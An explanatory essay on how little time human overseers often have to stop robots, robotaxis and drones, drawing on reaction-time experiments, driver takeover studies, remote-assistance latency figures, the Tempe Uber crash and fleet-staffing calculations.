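# Safety Assurance for AI-Controlled Robots When Human Oversight Time Is Short

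## What an oversight window is and why it shrinks

One of the oldest safeguards for software-controlled robots, such as driverless taxis, warehouse robots, crop-inspection drones and car-welding arms, is a person who watches them and can stop them. This works only if the person can notice that something is wrong, understand it and act before the harm happens. Safety assurance, the work of showing with evidence that a machine is acceptably safe for its job, becomes much harder when the robot can do damage faster than a person can respond.

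A worker teaching a robot arm a new movement stands within its reach, holding a control box called a teach pendant. He presses the button that should lift the arm, but the arm moves towards his hand instead. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) describes an experiment in which Sugimoto and colleagues staged this kind of surprise. Participants pressed stop after about half a second on average, but a designer who allows for slow responses (the average plus two standard deviations) must allow 1.42 seconds. If the hand is 30 cm away and the arm moves at 14 cm per second, contact comes after about 2.1 seconds, so even a worker who takes 1.42 seconds presses stop in time. At 25 cm per second, contact comes after 1.2 seconds, and the arm hits that worker before he presses stop.

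Helander and colleagues give a general formula for whether a worker can stop a robot arm in time. An arm at distance *d*, approaching at speed *v*, makes contact after *d*/*v* seconds. The worker needs time to perceive the movement (*T*p), decide that it is dangerous (*T*d) and move a hand to the stop button (*T*m). The stop comes too late if *T*p + *T*d + *T*m ≥ *d*/*v*.

The oversight window runs from the moment an overseer could first notice a hazard to the last moment an intervention can still prevent the harm. For the worker, it opens when the arm starts to move the wrong way and closes slightly before contact, because the arm needs time to brake. The window is compressed when it is shorter than the time the responsible person needs to intervene. At 25 cm per second, it is compressed for the slow worker but more than long enough for the average one.

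The faster speed in this example, 250 mm per second, is the ceiling that the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, gives for any part of a robot while someone teaches it. Helander and colleagues called this figure "clearly arbitrary" and knew of only one recommended speed, the 14 cm per second, that was based on an experiment with people. Newer pendants remove the time a worker would need to reach for a stop button. They have a switch that the worker must hold half-pressed, and the arm stops if the worker either lets go or clenches.

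"Compressed oversight window" is a working term for a problem that researchers study under several other names. Takeover research covers how quickly a driver can resume control of a car, supervisory control research covers people who direct and monitor automated machines, and runtime assurance research covers simpler, verified components that override an untrusted controller before it crosses a safety limit.

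### Four causes of compression

Speed is the most obvious reason the window shrinks. In a small pilot experiment by Helander and colleagues, nine men pressed a stop button whenever a robot arm overshot its target. They reacted faster when the arm moved faster, but the overshoot still grew from 6 cm at 15 cm per second to 10.9 cm at 45 cm per second. Cars leave even less time to intervene. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo robotaxi had been travelling at 17 mph when it struck a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, and the remote human helper became involved only after the collision. The car was controlled by an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving. Fast movement around a robot also shortens the window, for example when a person runs in front of a slow robot.

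A slow link shortens the oversight window because the supervisor sees the hazard late and must send a command early. If harm follows *T* seconds after a hazard appears, and a signal takes *δ* seconds each way, a remote supervisor has at most *T* − 2*δ* seconds to respond, and no window at all if the link breaks. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad (*Advice, not control*, 2026). About half of its agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). For them the round trip takes roughly half a second, in which a car at 17 mph covers nearly four metres. Those are medians, so half of the signals take longer. After questioning the industry about its remote staff, US Senator Edward Markey told the national road safety regulator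 that he had found companies apply different standards for this delay (Markey, 2026).

The third cause is that many vehicles share each human agent. Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. One agent can cover that many because the cars drive themselves and send a question only when they need an answer, but questions queue when many cars need answers at once. This happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a human check first, and with more than 7,000 dark signals to cross that day, the requests piled up. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. At least three of its cars got in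 the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed 40 minutes, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of the city hearing that followed. Even if an agent responds quickly, the answer can arrive late because the question has spent most of its window in a queue.

Pressure to keep work moving changes how people use the time they have to intervene, without changing its length. Helander and colleagues explain the effect with signal detection theory, a standard account of how people decide on uncertain evidence whether something is there. The worker presses stop once a movement looks suspicious enough. In the theory, the best threshold is ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × *g*, where *p* is the share of movements that are unsafe and *g* is the ratio of what is at stake in judging a safe movement to what is at stake in judging a dangerous one. The first factor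 is 99 if one movement in a hundred is unsafe and 999 if one in a thousand is. A more reliable robot therefore makes the worker slower to stop it. A manager who insists on keeping the line moving also raises the threshold, because raising the stakes of a needless stop increases *g*. Real people shift their thresholds less than the theory prescribes, but in the same direction.

The same time pressure affects anyone who has to approve a restart or clear a queue of requests. OSHA lists time pressure among the sources of robot hazards, giving the example of a hurried worker who resumes operations without noticing where a colleague is standing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper about far larger risks, offers a useful test for such approvals. The person signing off must have good enough information, enough time to judge it, the standing to object, and some way to change what happens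 next. If any of these is missing, the approval becomes largely formal, as when someone clicks "yes" with less time than a real check takes.

### What the person is there to do

How much this matters depends on the person's role. A person in the loop takes part in the decision. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes this as keeping people able to intervene in every decision cycle. In the simplest version, the robot proposes an action and waits for approval. The window is then as long as the robot can safely wait. An arm at rest over a workbench can wait for hours, but a car stopped in a live traffic lane or a drone with a draining battery cannot.

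A person on the loop watches the robot act by itself and can intervene. The robot continues unless the person steps in, so each second of hesitation uses up part of the oversight window. People can have good reasons to hesitate. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), one participant supervising an exploring robot reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds when it got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Waiting was reasonable there, but it would be dangerous with the arm 30 cm from a hand.

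In remote assistance, a distant person gives advice or answers to a robot that keeps control of its own motion. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. The car requests information about an unclear scene, keeps using its own sensors while it waits, and remains in control throughout. The advice can still determine what the robot does. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives no sign that the agent was in a hurry, so the case is not evidence of compression, but it does show that a person can give the wrong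 answer even with enough time.

In remote driving, a remote operator directly controls steering, braking and acceleration. Delay does the most harm in this role because every steering correction has to travel over the communication link. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked seven companies about their remote staff, and only Tesla reported that it authorises them to drive its robotaxis, according to SOFX's *AV Companies Hid Their Human Backstop From the Public, Senate Report Finds* (2026).

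Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, disputes the line between assisting and driving, arguing that a single additional input can be enough to make someone a driver. On his reading, a car that requests help may drop for a few tens of seconds to the level of automation at which a human has to supervise the driving, then return to its previous level. The Austin case lends his argument some support, because the stationary car moved off after a one-word answer from an agent in Michigan. Whether or not the law calls that agent a driver, the safety of the next few seconds depended partly on the answer. Outsiders cannot tell how often agents intervene, because the companies refused to tell Markey.

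### Oversight and control

Laws and company statements often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates them by timing and by level. Control is meant to prevent failures before or during operation, through measures such as a software speed limit, a safety cage or a person whose approval the machine needs. Oversight works mostly after the event or at the level of policy, through measures such as audits, accident reports and liability. It is meant to detect failures, repair the damage or give people reasons to do better next time. A company can report accidents thoroughly and still have no control over what its robot does in the next second.

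Oversight and control combine in what Manheim and Homewood call active oversight, where a person monitors a running system (oversight) and steps in (control). An oversight window measures whether this combination can work. For it to work, they say, the supervisor has to understand the system and be able to intervene before the harm occurs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes the overseer's capability (authority, skill, willingness, and a correct picture of the situation) from the feasibility of the intervention at that moment. Better training improves capability but does little to make intervention feasible in a window of 200 milliseconds.

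Some machines never meet the timing condition. Manheim and Homewood's example is a car's fuel injection system, which runs too quickly for anyone to supervise. Engineers handle it by fixing strict limits in advance and enforcing them automatically. This works well, but the limits suffice without human oversight only if the designers formalise all the relevant systems and every scenario in which the limits must apply. They can do that for a fuel pump, but it is much harder for a robot that clears tables in strangers' kitchens and for the kind of software that now runs it.

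### Controllers that learn from data

A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. The most general kind at present is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe its inputs and outputs in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*. At each step, the model receives one or more camera images, an instruction such as "pick up the red block and place it in the bowl", and, in many systems, the robot's own joint positions and speeds. It outputs a motion command, for example a velocity for the gripper or a torque for each joint. Some models output a short sequence of future commands from a single observation of the scene.

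The model is a conditional distribution π(*a* | *o*, *l*), which assigns a probability to every possible action *a* given the observations so far, *o*, and the instruction, *l*. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text from the web. They then fine-tune it on recordings of robots doing tasks, many of them under human control, adjusting its parameters to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. One widely used collection holds about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot.

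Nobody writes down what the robot must never do during this process. The basic training objective rewards agreement with the demonstrations and has no separate term for harm. It constrains the model only in the situations that the demonstrations cover, and the possible combinations of image and instruction are far too many to list or test. Small errors also add up, because a slightly wrong movement puts the robot in a position that no demonstrator recorded, where its next movement is even less reliable. An engineer can therefore measure how a VLA model behaves on many trials but cannot specify its behaviour completely at design time. Manheim and Homewood's fixed limits would need that complete specification to ensure safety on their own.

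Relying on a human watcher as a fallback still requires that person to have enough time to act. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes how, in robot learning, constant monitoring limits how many robots anyone can run, while removing it leaves unfamiliar failures without a reliable response. A late intervention may save the object in the gripper without preventing a dangerous contact. Automatic checks can add delay too, and Li and colleagues point out that this delay can make a correct decision useless in situations that last milliseconds.

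Designers can limit the conditions a robot has to handle by defining its operational design domain, the stated set of conditions (place, speed, weather, people present) in which it is meant to work. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4, which the NTSB explains as a system that does all the driving without human intervention, but only within restricted areas or conditions, and that must bring itself to a safe stop when something fails. Such statements become outdated when the robot's use changes. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car that pulls over and awaits instructions, on the assumption that someone will be there to notice if it has made an error. If the car carries parcels instead of passengers, there may be nobody there to notice.

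## How long a person needs to step in

Suppose a remote supervisor has to stop a driverless car when a cyclist falls in front of it. The car or the supervisor has to detect the cyclist, the video has to reach the supervisor, the supervisor has to understand it and decide, the command has to travel back, and then the car has to brake. All of this must fit into the time before the collision:

*T* ≥ *t*detect + *δ*up + *t*human + *δ*down + *t*stop

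Here *T* is the time from when an overseer could first notice the hazard to when the harm occurs, so the oversight window is *T* − *t*stop. This window must be at least as long as the sum of the other four terms. The two *δ* terms are the network delays in each direction, which are zero for an overseer on site.

For a vehicle that approaches an obstacle at a steady speed *v*, the same condition is easier to picture in metres. Braking at a constant rate *a* takes *v*²/2*a* metres, so the vehicle stops in time if its distance *d* from the obstacle satisfies

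*d* ≥ *v* × (*t*detect + *δ*up + *t*human + *δ*down) + *v*²/2*a*

In this example, a remotely supervised car is travelling at 35 mph, or 15.6 metres per second. The calculation assumes instant detection, a human response time of 2.72 seconds (an average from studies of drivers), a network delay of 0.25 seconds each way (Waymo's figure for its staff abroad) and braking at 6 m/s², a firm stop on a dry road. The car needs about 71 metres to stop, including about 50 metres before the brakes engage. With an automatic system that has an assumed reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the same car stops in about 24 metres. If the cyclist falls 50 metres ahead, the remotely supervised car hits him at full speed, while the car with the automatic system stops about 26 metres before reaching him.

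The person's 2.72 seconds account for about 43 of the 71 metres, and the network accounts for only 8. So the result depends mostly on *t*human, which is the hardest term to determine.

### What takeover studies measure

Most evidence on *t*human comes from cars that drive themselves and then ask the driver to take over. Researchers measure takeover time from the request or critical event to the driver's first deliberate control action, usually defined as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared mean takeover times from 129 studies. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds, according to the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026).

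Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond sooner when the situation is urgent, when they have already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request comes as a sound or vibration instead of only as a light or text. Holding a device or doing any task that takes their eyes off the road slows them down. Age had no consistent effect. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task averaged 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

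Times from real cars can be shorter than times from simulators. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. With that average, the remotely supervised car in the example would still need about 46 metres to stop, nearly twice the distance the automatic one needs.

In other respects, people respond faster in the laboratory than they would in practice, because participants know that a request is coming. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) gives an average of 2.63 seconds for drivers who expected a request, and multiplies it by 1.35 to estimate 3.55 seconds for a surprised driver. The study did not measure the 3.55 seconds directly, and the factor comes from earlier work on road design standards.

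### Why the average misleads

A window set at the average takeover time is too short for a large share of the people who use the system. Even if the window is long enough for 95% of responses, a fleet that needs a person to step in a thousand times a year will have fifty responses that come too late. The harm comes from those fifty, and the average contains almost no information about them.

A few people take much longer than average to take over control. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes an experiment with 97 drivers in simulators at University College London and Loughborough University. While the simulated car drove itself along a motorway, participants watched films, played Tetris, read magazines, did puzzles, sipped water or pretended to eat popcorn. After two to four minutes, a beep and a message signalled them to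 take over. Average times for each activity ranged from 3.08 to 5.25 seconds, but individual times ranged from 0.70 to 24.40 seconds. The slowest driver had been reading a magazine, and some people doing puzzles lost time putting the cap back on a pen.

Helander and colleagues' rule from the robot-arm experiments, the average plus two standard deviations, gives a takeover time of 12.3 seconds for the Loughborough drivers who had been holding a phone. Over the same network, the car in the example would need about 220 metres to stop. These figures overstate what would happen in an emergency, because no crash was imminent in the simulator and the researchers had told participants to take over when they felt ready. Across the literature, however, Zhang and colleagues found that the average and the spread rise together, so conditions that slow the typical driver also make the slowest drivers harder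 to predict.

### A fast reaction can be a poor one

People can react faster when they get less warning, but they may also perform worse. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers reacted in 2.10 seconds when they had five seconds before the hazard and in 2.89 seconds when they had seven. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), which applies takeover research to drone controllers, notes that the drivers with seven seconds drove better. It also cites an experiment in which drivers responded equally fast whether the request came four or six seconds before a bank of fog, which suggests that they grabbed the wheel without first assessing the situation.

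The same pattern appears with longer warnings. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning but most safely with seven. In another, drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds of warning.

A driver's first control action can be misleading because the driver may still be distracted, as happened with phone users in the Department for Transport's experiment. At University College London, only 12% of drivers playing Tetris on a phone had fully put the game away when they started to drive, compared with 90% of those reading a magazine. At Loughborough, where drivers had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control, 83% of the Tetris players put it away. According to the department's summary, phone users took over sooner because they skipped putting the game away,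 but in its results drivers with a handheld phone were the slowest group at both sites, and many of them were late and still distracted.

In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) assess the speed and quality of takeovers separately. They used questionnaires and eye tracking to analyse 466 takeovers by 57 drivers in a simulator. Situation awareness, or how well the driver perceives and understands the surroundings and can predict what comes next, mainly helped to predict how quickly drivers made their first reflexive responses. The quality of the manoeuvre depended more on spare capacity, the gap between what the driver can handle and what the situation demands. An alarm can trigger a reflexive response, but it doesn't increase an overloaded driver's spare capacity.

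Even a good driver needs time after the first action. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) studied driving on real roads in cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. It found 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when its assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the smallest time to collision in the next five seconds was lower than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch. These results show that the danger continues after the moment when most experiments stop timing the driver. They do not show that the takeovers made things worse, because drivers tend to take over because a gap is already shrinking.

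Liang, Calvert and van Lint use "takeover buffer" for the warning time left after a driver has taken control. In their review, they subtract takeover times from the warning times that earlier experiments recommended, and get an average buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. In a simulator experiment with 57 drivers, they found that buffers of 5 to 6 seconds gave the best safety and comfort (*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, 2025). Every driver got seven seconds of warning before reaching a crash ahead. A buffer of that size leaves one or two of those seconds for the takeover, which is less than many drivers need. In denser traffic, drivers braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt less safe.

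Liang and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive time budget, in which the car predicts how long the driver will need and adds a suitable buffer. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) tested warnings of 4, 8 and 12 seconds and also recommends adapting them, with longer warnings for complex scenes with no immediate danger. Longer warnings suit roadworks that the car can recognise from far away. For sudden hazards, the driver has only the time the hazard leaves. At 100 km/h, a car travels 240 metres in 8.65 seconds (the review's average takeover time plus its average buffer), so it has to recognise a situation it can't handle at least that far ahead.

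Warning drivers much earlier also has a drawback. Liang and colleagues' review describes an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the time budget grows past the driver's takeover time, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm.

### Remote staff start from further behind

A person in the driver's seat is close to the best case for stepping in quickly. They have been on this road for several minutes, and they can feel the car slow down or swerve, hear the traffic, and see the road without a network delay. They also have only one car to think about. A remote operator may know nothing about the scene until a request appears on the screen.

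People take in the gist of a scene within a fraction of a second, but they need much longer to understand what everyone in it is doing. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite earlier findings that a visually distracted driver needs about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, describe an experiment in which people watched clips of a three-lane road and then reproduced the positions of the cars. They needed between 7 and 20 seconds of video to place the cars well, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast the other cars were moving relative to their own.

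Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, measured how long people took to decide what a stopped car should do next. The study showed 52 people 360-degree videos from the viewpoint of a car that had stopped at an obstacle such as a closed gate, a diversion or a dead end. They pressed a key to choose between going ahead, left, right or in reverse. With no earlier view of the scene, they took an average of 5.81 seconds using an ordinary screen and 4.65 seconds using a headset. The estimated chance of a correct answer was 92% with the screen and 96% with the headset.

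These times leave out several parts of the job. Participants had no network delay, no alert to notice and no connection to open, and a new video was always about to start. They had only four possible answers, and the car was standing still. If a car moving at 35 mph depended on the same kind of judgement, it would travel about 119 metres before stopping, allowing 5.81 seconds for the judgement plus the network delay from the worked example. A supervisor could press a stop button sooner than that, without working out the best route, but only if they were already watching that car.

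Companies mostly avoid this by stopping the car first. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes the usual sequence: the car notifies the operator while bringing itself to a safe state, and the operator connects, assesses the scene and then takes over, typically with the car at a standstill. It calls switching smoothly between automated and remote driving without stopping "still unexplored". If the car can stop safely, the measured five or six seconds of thinking causes only a short delay, but it becomes dangerous when a moving robot's safety depends on the operator's answer.

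### How much the network adds

In 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected figures from seven companies for the delay between their vehicles and remote staff.

| Company | Average delay, one way | Worst case, one way |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | not reported |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not reported |
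| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | not reported |
| Zoox | not reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | none given | none given |

A car at 35 mph travels about 1.6 metres every 100 milliseconds. May Mobility's worst-case network delay would add a second to the round trip if it occurred in both directions, and the car would travel nearly 16 metres in that time. That delay is still shorter than the human response time in almost every takeover study, so a faster network would shorten the stopping distance only a little.

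Remote driving is more sensitive to delay because the operator keeps correcting the steering based on old images. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and reports that neither research nor a federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. Zoox told the senator that its car would not act on guidance based on outdated images if the guidance conflicted with reality. This protects the car from some bad advice, but it also requires the car to recognise the danger by itself.

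Averages are misleading here for the same reason they are for people. A designer needs to know how often the delay reaches 500 milliseconds and how long it stays there, but the figures that Markey's office published don't show either.

### Estimating how many people have not yet responded

Engineers in the nuclear industry have had to put a number on slow responses for decades. G. W. Hannaman and colleagues developed the human cognitive reliability curve in 1984, using data from power-plant simulators. It gives the probability that a person has not yet responded after *t* seconds:

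P(no response by *t*) = exp(−[((*t*/*T*½) − *B*)/*A*]^*β*)

*T*½ is the median response time, by which half of people have responded. *B* is the fraction of the median before which nobody responds, *A* stretches the curve, and *β* sets its shape. *A*, *B* and *β* depend on the kind of thinking involved. Skill-based work is practised and almost automatic, rule-based work follows a known procedure, and knowledge-based work means reasoning through an unfamiliar problem.

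For rule-based work, *A* is 0.601, *B* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.9. If the window is twice the median time, *t*/*T*½ is 2. Subtracting 0.6 and dividing by 0.601 gives 2.33, and raising that to the power of 0.9 gives 2.14. The probability that a person has not responded by the end of the window is therefore exp(−2.14), or about 12%. For the same window, it is about 2% for skill-based work and 19% for knowledge-based work. To reduce the rule-based figure to 1%, the window has to be about 3.9 times the median. If 5.81 seconds is a reasonable estimate of the median time for a remote decision on a screen, the window has to be more than 22 seconds.

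The curve is useful for showing how quickly the required time grows when a designer wants to cover almost everyone, but its exact percentages deserve little trust for robots. In a standard worked example, a crew has 79 seconds to shut down a reactor by hand. The median response time, adjusted for stress, is 32 seconds, and the curve gives a 0.3% chance of no response within the 79 seconds. The crew is trained, works as a team and follows a rehearsed procedure. Because the formula depends only on the ratio of *t* to *T*½, applying it to a robot assumes that three-second responses vary in the same proportions as half-minute responses, which control-room data cannot establish.

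The result also depends heavily on the median. With a window of 5 seconds, the rule-based figure is 12% if the median is 2.5 seconds and 19% if it is 3 seconds. Choosing the wrong kind of thinking can change the result even more, by up to a factor of a hundred. The formula covers only whether someone responds in time, so the remote agent in Austin who gave the wrong answer about the school bus would count as a success.

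The most important objection for robot supervision is that the curve treats a slow response and a missed hazard as the same thing. A supervisor who is looking elsewhere may never respond, but in the formula the chance of no response falls towards zero as time passes.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a safety driver behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and intervene. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

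The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at about 44 mph. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any hard response, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The driver had been looking down at a phone streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before the impact, took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before it and braked only afterwards.

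An attentive driver would probably have had enough time to stop. At 44 mph, the car covered about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. The average driver from the takeover studies would have needed about 86 metres to respond and stop, again with braking at 6 m/s². The NTSB also concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Allowing for braking, the driver had about 4 seconds to respond, which was too short for her because she was not watching.

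The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had not dealt adequately with automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Uber had cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one several months before the crash. It had a camera pointed at the driver but rarely reviewed the recordings.

People are bad at watching for rare events, even without a phone to distract them. In Norman Mackworth's experiments, published in 1948, participants watched a pointer move around a dial and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline a loss of vigilance. A reliable robot makes it worse because the person watching almost never finds a problem. This adds to the shift in threshold that Helander and colleagues describe.

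The out-of-the-loop problem affects even people who keep watching. While steering, a driver constantly makes small corrections and sees their effects, which keeps her understanding of the road situation up to date. Someone who only watches loses that feedback and has to rebuild that understanding when something goes wrong, often while already acting. In the Department for Transport's experiment, drivers looked mostly at the road ahead and the speedometer after a takeover request, and rarely checked their mirrors.

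### Better alerts and driver monitoring

A louder alert or a camera that detects distraction would help, and we can estimate how much. One could argue that Tempe was an equipment failure and that either measure would solve the problem.

A better alert saves a fraction of a second. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, drivers who had been on the phone took 2.56 seconds to respond to a visual request and 2.11 seconds when a sound came with it. At 35 mph, a car travels about 7 metres in the 0.45 seconds saved. Adding a sound is cheap and well worth doing, but the gain is small next to the 47 metres that separate the remotely supervised car from the automatic one.

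An alert also has to come early enough, which requires the robot to detect the danger in time. Uber's software did not detect it until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Even if Uber had removed the one-second pause and the driver had responded instantly, the car would have needed more than 30 metres to stop and would have had only about 23. Drivers often notice a problem before their car detects it. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of takeovers involving braking or steering, the driver had begun to intervene before the assistance switched off.

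Driver monitoring addresses the failure in Tempe more directly, because a warning to look up does not depend on the software recognising a pedestrian. But the technology is less settled than its supporters suggest. Liang and colleagues call visual attention signals ready for deployment in the text of their review, yet rate them only "emerging" in their comparison table, where they note that cameras are sensitive to lighting and obstructions. Cameras also measure only where a person is looking, and someone can look at the road without understanding what is happening on it.

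Monitoring works best where a person who is paying attention has enough time to act. The Tempe driver would have had about 4 seconds to act if a camera had made her look up when the sensors first detected Herzberg. But the supervisor whose car is 50 metres from a fallen cyclist has only 1.9 seconds and needs 3.2, even if he has been watching the whole time.

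## Supervising many robots from a distance

The supervisor in the cyclist example watches only one car. Most remote staff look after many robots, so a robot that needs help may have to wait while they help another.

### How many robots one person can handle

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise at once. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), estimate it with a simple ratio:

FO = AT / IT

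Activity time (AT) is how long a robot keeps making useful progress after an instruction. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person spends on the robot each time it needs attention. If a robot works for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can keep about six going. An ordinary car has a fan-out of one because it needs its driver's attention nearly all the time it is moving. A factory robot that takes a day to set up and then runs for months has a very high fan-out.

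Olsen and Wood tested the ratio by having people race each other for prize money, using simulated robots to search mazes. Each person had 18 robots, far more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured fan-out, the average number of robots moving. Fan-out was 1.46 with the most basic robots, which stopped at the first obstacle, 2.94 with robots that bounced off obstacles, and 5.11 with robots that planned a path around them. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the planning robots reached 9.09. Tripling the speed of the basic robots lowered their fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, so people could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

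Interaction time grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, remembering what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. The first two take longer when there are more robots, so doubling the time a robot can work alone does not quite double the fan-out. Olsen and Wood first measured how long a robot could run unattended, but this overestimated how long people actually left it alone, because they stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot to get past an obstacle. The robots in the study could not crash, so people would probably trust real ones less.

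Adding robots can make the overall result worse. In an experiment reported in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), 16 people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a building within eight minutes. They scored a point for each object and lost one for each robot still inside at the end. Scores were highest with four to six robots. With eight, people sent too many into the building and could not get them all out in time. They could have left two robots outside, but only three of the 16 did.

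In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied the fan-out ratio to drones that inspect buildings. Pilots wore a headset that showed the drones moving around a miniature city, and they could take manual control of any drone. In early trials, each drone needed a restart after charging about every 526 seconds, which took about 5 seconds of the pilot's attention. About every 1,050 seconds, each drone lost its GPS signal and had to be flown by hand, which took 38 seconds. Each drone also needed a new route about every 1,050 seconds, which took 51 seconds to plan. Overall, each drone needed attention every 263 seconds, for an average of 24.8 seconds. Dividing 263 by 24.8 gives a fan-out of 10.6.

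A pilot with 10.6 drones would have no free time, and the drones would have to need help exactly in turn to avoid waiting. Real requests bunch together, so some drones wait. A standard queueing model with one person, a fixed number of machines and random timing can estimate the wait from the two averages. With ten drones, the average wait is about 39 seconds per request, and only about eight drones are working at any moment.

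Xu and colleagues then had six experienced pilots supervise five, ten and fifteen drones in simulated seven-minute missions. They paused each mission three times and asked the pilots about the progress of the inspection and the condition of the drones, such as which had stopped and why.

| Drones per pilot | Average wait (calculated) | Score on drone condition, 0 to 1 | Inspection points covered per drone |
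|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 s | 0.86 | 39.6 |
| 10 | 39 s | 0.63 | 38.2 |
| 15 | 104 s | 0.61 | 32.1 |

The sample is small, but the results suggest that setting staffing by output alone is risky. Pilots covered about 480 points in total with fifteen drones and about 380 with ten, but with fifteen they lost track of much of what was happening to individual drones. One pilot said he would be comfortable with five in the real world and would fly fifteen only in a simulator. Xu and colleagues call 10.6 an upper bound, because delays and degraded video would lengthen each interaction outside the laboratory, and they treat five to ten as the practical range.

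Fan-out measures how many robots a person can keep busy, but its formula does not account for deadlines. A hovering drone can usually wait 39 seconds, but a robot with a five-second oversight window cannot, even if its fan-out is ten.

### When many robots ask at once

The number of agents needed for remote assistance depends on the number of vehicles (*N*), the number of requests each vehicle makes per minute (*λ*), and the minutes an agent spends on each request (*s*). The average number of busy agents is *N* × *λ* × *s*, as long as there are enough agents to keep up.

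Waymo has 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles. If each vehicle made one request an hour and each request took 30 seconds, an average of 3,000 × 1/60 × 0.5 = 25 agents would be busy. Both figures are assumptions, since Waymo does not disclose how often its cars ask for help. At these rates, the fleet would send 50 requests a minute and the agents could answer 140, so almost every car would get an agent immediately.

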